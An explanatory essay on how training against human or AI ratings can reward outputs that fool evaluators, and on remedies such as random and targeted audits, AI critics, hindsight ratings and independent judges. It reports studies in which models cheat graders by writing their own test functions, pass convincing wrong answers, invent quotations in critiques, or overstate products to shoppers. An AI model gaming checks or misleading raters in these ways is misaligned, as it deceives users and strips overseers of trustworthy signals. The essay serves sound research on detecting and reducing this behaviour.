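The second result is weak. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The first correction also had an advantage because it queried the simulated rater about all eight answers, while standard training queried it only about the chosen one. The simulated rater was also far from human, since it was a frozen copy of the starting model that preferred answers more predictable to it.

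More importantly for rater exploitation, all the labels came from what the experiment defined as true utility, so the corrections address the reward model's errors. If the labels came from people who make mistakes, the same method would optimize for their ratings instead of true utility.

When s is 1, the correction replaces the predicted reward for each of the three programs with the value it takes as true. If that value is R*, the rewards for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0, and training selects A, the correct program. If it is the reviewers' approval rate, the rewards become 0.70, 0.05 and 0.80, and training selects C, which exploits the reviewers. In the earlier example, ordinary updates led from B to A before reaching C, but the correction would go directly to C.

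### What would distinguish exposure from amplification

Each account predicts a different pattern over several rounds:

| | Approval | Accuracy | False positive rate | Approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | May dip when raters catch a trick, then rises | Rises | Falls when raters catch a trick, but may rise later | Falls |
| Removal of visible errors only | Rises | Rises, then levels off | Rises | Stays the same |
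| Amplification | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Rises | Rises |

Approval eventually rises in every row, so a developer who watches only approval cannot tell the three apart. The false positive rate is also ambiguous. It can rise later even under exposure, because the errors that raters catch disappear first. The last column distinguishes the three, but measuring it requires an independent audit of the outputs that raters approved.

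A direct test would run several rounds on questions with known answers and keep those answers out of training. One group of policies would train on fresh labels in each round, and another would train equally long against a frozen reward model. Raters in later rounds would also judge saved outputs from the first round, to show whether the outputs had become more convincing or the raters had become better or worse at judging.

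No published experiment appears to have done this with a language model and real raters. The closest match is another part of the Atari study, in which Ibarz and colleagues had human contractors supply the comparisons instead of a program. The contractors labelled new clips about every six hours throughout training, and the game's score independently measured success.

On most games, the agents did about as well as with the program's labels, but they did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalized deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. Random labelling mistakes also contributed to its poor performance.

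Repeated collection did not remove these problems, because the new labels reflected the same priorities as the old ones. Additional human feedback still improved performance on Pong significantly. The evidence is limited, because Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using only one human-labelled run per game. A contractor who dislikes deaths also has a different goal from the game's designers, which is not quite the same as being fooled.

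Real annotators also judged Meta's chat model, which went through 15 versions. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Nie and colleagues also report that the model followed instructions 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%. The model clearly improved in some respects, but an engaging conversation can't be checked against a correct answer, so higher engagement is consistent with all three rows of the table.

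For language models, the closest test with known answers used simulated raters. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had smaller models supervise larger ones on school mathematics problems and database queries. In each round, the larger model wrote new pairs of answers and the smaller one chose an answer from each pair. The researchers then trained the larger model on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

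Over several rounds, accuracy improved little or not at all, and sometimes fell. The same procedure did improve accuracy on the mathematics problems when a judge that had the right answers made the choices. The unreliable labels were therefore the obstacle, and collecting more of them from the current policy did not overcome it. They also made strong training risky, since accuracy improved only under a fairly strong drift penalty, whereas a weaker penalty gave better results with accurate labels. Flat accuracy is closer to amplification than to exposure, but it doesn't show whether the wrong answers became more convincing to the smaller model.

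Ye and colleagues had more success using the comparisons differently. Raters chose between an answer in the original training data and a new one from the model, and the researchers replaced some of the original answers that raters rejected. They then retrained from the base model, so a bad round could affect the next one only through the answers it changed.

They also ran two rounds with people, who had 30 to 60 seconds to compare each pair of answers to general instructions. With a weak drift penalty, the model improved quickly under DPO and then levelled off. The results looked most like the simulations with accurate comparisons, which suggests that the participants found these answers fairly easy to compare. GPT-4o scored the resulting models by comparing their answers with reference answers, so this part of the study had no independent ground truth.

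## How evaluator error can be measured and reduced during training

A developer who has only ratings will often judge their quality by whether raters agree. In the route-finding example, this test favours the wrong program. Reviewers approve program C, which fails on large maps, 80% of the time, and program A, which is correct, 70% of the time, so two reviewers picked at random give the same verdict on C 68% of the time and on A only 58% of the time. A developer who dropped reviewers for disagreeing with the majority on C would remove the only people who had noticed the fault.

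Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of this point for training against an automatic check. If the check accepts the same outputs in two cases, one where all of them are correct and one where some are wrong, then the training record, including every output, verdict and update, looks the same in both. An alarm computed from that record must therefore go off equally often whether or not the check has accepted wrong outputs. The proof also applies to human raters who share a blind spot, meaning that their verdicts would be the same in both cases.

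Majority voting removes only the mistakes that most raters don't share. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict, from about five ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so nearly one verdict in five was still wrong.

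### What an independent check has to add

A check on a rating is useful when the checker has time or evidence that the first rater lacked. The reviewer who had ten minutes and two small maps could be checked by someone with a full day, or by a test on a map with several thousand flights. A second reviewer with the same ten minutes and the same two maps mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. The rater who saw only an installation log lacked the discarded error message, and the user with a false booking confirmation lacked evidence that only came with the evening at the theatre.

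Giving evaluators more time reduces their errors only if they use it well. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants could research a GPT-4 model's long answers online, and they knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

A developer can give better-informed checkers a random sample of the outputs that raters approved. If the checkers find that 28 of 200 are wrong, an estimated 14% of approved outputs are wrong, with a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 40%, but not a rise to 17%. Planting known errors in the outputs raters review is cheaper and directly measures the share they catch, though a trained policy would make different errors.

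### How much auditing changes the incentive

The same checks can also change what training rewards. Suppose the developer replaces a random share a of the labels with the truth, 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. On average, A now earns 0.70 × (1 − a) + a = 0.70 + 0.30a, and C earns 0.80 × (1 − a) = 0.80 − 0.80a. A earns more once

0.70 + 0.30a > 0.80 − 0.80a, which means a > 0.10/1.10, or about 9%.

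More generally, if raters approve the wrong output more often than the right one by a margin g, the share of labels audited must exceed g/(1 + g). A margin of 0.4 means auditing about 29% of labels, and the threshold never rises above half.

At the threshold, the two programs receive the same reward, so training does not change their relative odds. Auditing 20% of labels gives A a lead of 0.12, which at β = 10 multiplies the odds in its favour by 3.3. Auditing 30% gives it a lead of 0.23, which multiplies the odds by 10.

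The calculation assumes that auditors are always right and that the policy can't predict which outputs they will examine. If auditors examined only short programs to save time, the policy could write longer versions of C and keep earning 0.80. The calculation also assumes that training responds to the average reward of each program, which requires a reward model that can distinguish A from C.

Auditors make mistakes too. Let m be the chance that an auditor misses the fault in C, and w the chance that an auditor wrongly rejects A. The threshold becomes

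a > 0.10/(1.10 − m − w).

| Auditor misses the fault in C | Auditor wrongly rejects A | Share of labels to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 17% |
| 56% | 10% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | no share is enough |

The third row uses the rates for the experts in *EduPanel*. Auditors that weak would still be useful here, but auditing would cost two and a half times as much.

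Assuming a fixed miss rate is optimistic, however, because the policy can also search for errors that auditors miss. Suppose it finds a wrong program, E, that reviewers approve 75% of the time and auditors always approve. E earns 0.75 + 0.25a, which is more than A earns at any a below 100%. With 20% of labels audited, C falls to 0.64, A rises to 0.76, and E gets 0.80, so the audits would lead the policy to write E instead of C.

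### Audits in training experiments

This also assumes that the policy can write A. On a problem it can't solve, it can only produce a convincing failure or an obvious one. Replacing some labels with 0 lowers the reward for convincing failures, but they still earn more than obvious ones unless a caught error carries an extra penalty.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote programs for coding exercises. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader then ran. This is signal gaming more than deception, but the same arithmetic applies. The reward was 3.5 for an accepted program, 0.5 for a rejected one, and −2.5 for a cheat that the full test suite exposed. At the start, 24% of outputs were cheats.

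When the researchers audited a third of accepted programs at random, cheating rose to between 46% and 56% of outputs, about the same as with no audits. A likely reason is that a cheat still earned an average reward of 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5 = 1.5, three times as much as an honest failure. Random audits would have had to cover more than half of accepted programs for cheating to earn less than honest failure.

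Targeting the audits made it possible to use about half as many. The training method, GRPO, compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A cheat gains most when nearly all the other attempts fail, so the researchers audited every accepted attempt on the problems with the fewest acceptances. Cheating fell to almost zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. In a related comparison without the penalty, where a caught cheat got only the score of an ordinary failure, targeted audits left cheating at 46%. Targeting failed when the audit budget covered 10% of accepted programs and succeeded at 20%.

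Moya and colleagues had success with random audits in a simpler task, where a small model had to replace every digit in a sequence but the automatic check covered only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Without audits, the check accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues used the audits to lower the probability of known errors directly, with adjustable strength. They had first shown the model correct answers to such problems, so it could switch to those instead.

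Both experiments tested audits against a policy that was learning to pass a flawed check, which is better evidence than most proposals have. But the auditor in each was a program that always had the correct answer. Li and colleagues warn that an auditor with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots, as program E illustrates. Safety filters, penalties for agreement and the steering correction similarly depend on whatever detector or standard of truth they use.

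### Critiques that help people find errors

When no complete test exists, a person has to do the audit, and an AI system might help that person notice more faults. The best-known early attempt is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and comments on the answer's faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the system.

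To train a critic model, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded each change and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could judge each critique by whether it caught the known bug. When the researchers skipped inserting bugs, raters agreed less and the critics were much worse.

The critic caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported nonexistent bugs less often than it did alone, and they found more bugs than people working without it.

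The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques. Some of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive false criticism could also lower a rating. Still, the 6% suggests that a second rating without critiques adds little.

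Critiques therefore reduced evaluator error on the inserted bugs, where the truth was known. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved ratings because of the expense. They assumed that better ratings would lead to a better policy, but cautioned that critics might introduce consistent biases that training could exploit.

Later studies with people found that the form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for people. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence the fact-checker had found, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing the verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on the fact-checker too much.

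These gains faded as raters became more experienced, until the evidence no longer helped and the more leading kinds of assistance made raters less accurate. The ground truth also came from human raters, though more careful ones.

Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of help for evaluators. In one study, 192 people answered hard questions with a model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. In the second study, the model's guidance on how to check its claims gave no overall advantage either.

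None of these studies with people involved a policy that was learning to get past the assisted rater. Kenton and colleagues tested this with an AI judge, in the same mathematics experiment where a policy learned to impersonate the judge. They added a critic, the same model in a second role, and trained it to win whenever the solution lost. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without the critic, and stayed near that level as training continued. This stability matters because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

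In early runs, the critic's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critiques included made-up quotations and claims that the solution was based on a misreading of the question. Using a critic that was not trained alongside the policy brought no improvement. Using the correct answers to train the critic to persuade the judge of the truth worked, but slowly.

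*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which did not train a policy either, found that critics reliably helped under two conditions. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. People who rely too much on an AI system's verdict don't meet the second condition.

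### Ratings given after the consequences

Raters can also be better informed if they wait to see how the advice turns out before rating it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict its outcome, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer gives a good rating at the time, but would give a much lower one after delivery.

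Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, decided what to buy, was told whether the product met the customer's requirement, and only then compared two assistants. Because the simulated outcome depended on the product, not on the assistant's description of it, the assistant could gain nothing by exaggerating. In principle, this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate.

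In one experiment, researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons, rated either immediately or in hindsight. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the buyer's requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both.

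The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two trained assistants. Each person rated their assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
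| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the assistants apart before the outcome, so a developer who collected ratings only at that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Hindsight reduced evaluator error here, and Liang and colleagues tested it on the relevant case, policies trained to earn the ratings. However, the raters during training were simulated, and the study with people covered only ten shopping scenarios. The outcome was also unusually easy to reveal, since a single fact settled whether the purchase was a mistake. People who bought nothing received no new information, so hindsight in this study would not have corrected an assistant that talked customers out of good purchases. Hindsight would help with program C only if someone ran the program on a large map before giving the rating.

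### Sparse expert feedback in words

The practical reason for using hurried raters is that careful ones are expensive. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to get more from each expert judgement by collecting a written assessment instead of only a score. Otherwise, they followed the usual method of alternating between training the language model and refitting a reward model on fresh labels.

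They tested this on two tasks with no right answer. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. They defined full improvement as the gain from training directly on the stand-in's scores, which used around 100,000 assessments.

For the stories, the original reward model achieved 8% of the full gain before overoptimization set in. Fine-tuning the reward model on fresh written assessments achieved about 80% of the gain with as few as one-twentieth of the assessments used in direct training, and the full gain with a third as many. For the research plans, fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a tenth as many. Adding the feedback to the reward model's instructions instead of retraining it achieved at most about 35% of the gain on either task, and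 for the plans this was no better than leaving the reward model unchanged.

The expert's comments clearly helped. A reward model trained on the same number of scores without comments matched the expert after each update, but the policy began to exploit it again within 200 training steps. A reward model trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

This method uses labels more efficiently but does not reduce evaluator error. Ye and Benton tested it against policies that were optimizing hard for approval, and it corrected the reward model's errors as they appeared. However, the expert's score was also the measure of success, so flaws the expert overlooked did not count against the policy.

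The savings could still pay for better raters. If a developer needs a tenth as many labels, raters can spend 100 minutes on each program instead of ten without working more hours in total, which is enough time to try a large map. It is unknown whether human experts' comments would teach a reward model as much as Claude's did.

### AI raters as substitutes

Replacing human raters with AI makes labels cheaper, but it replaces human errors with the AI's own. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, restricting its reasoning so that it often failed. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve, so their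 different training had not made their judgements independent.

Making the judge work out its own answer before using the one it was judging cut its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, from 72% to about 1%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had left the rate at 72%, because its working followed the answer it was shown. A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare, so it suits arithmetic better than route-finding programs, which can be correct in many different ways.
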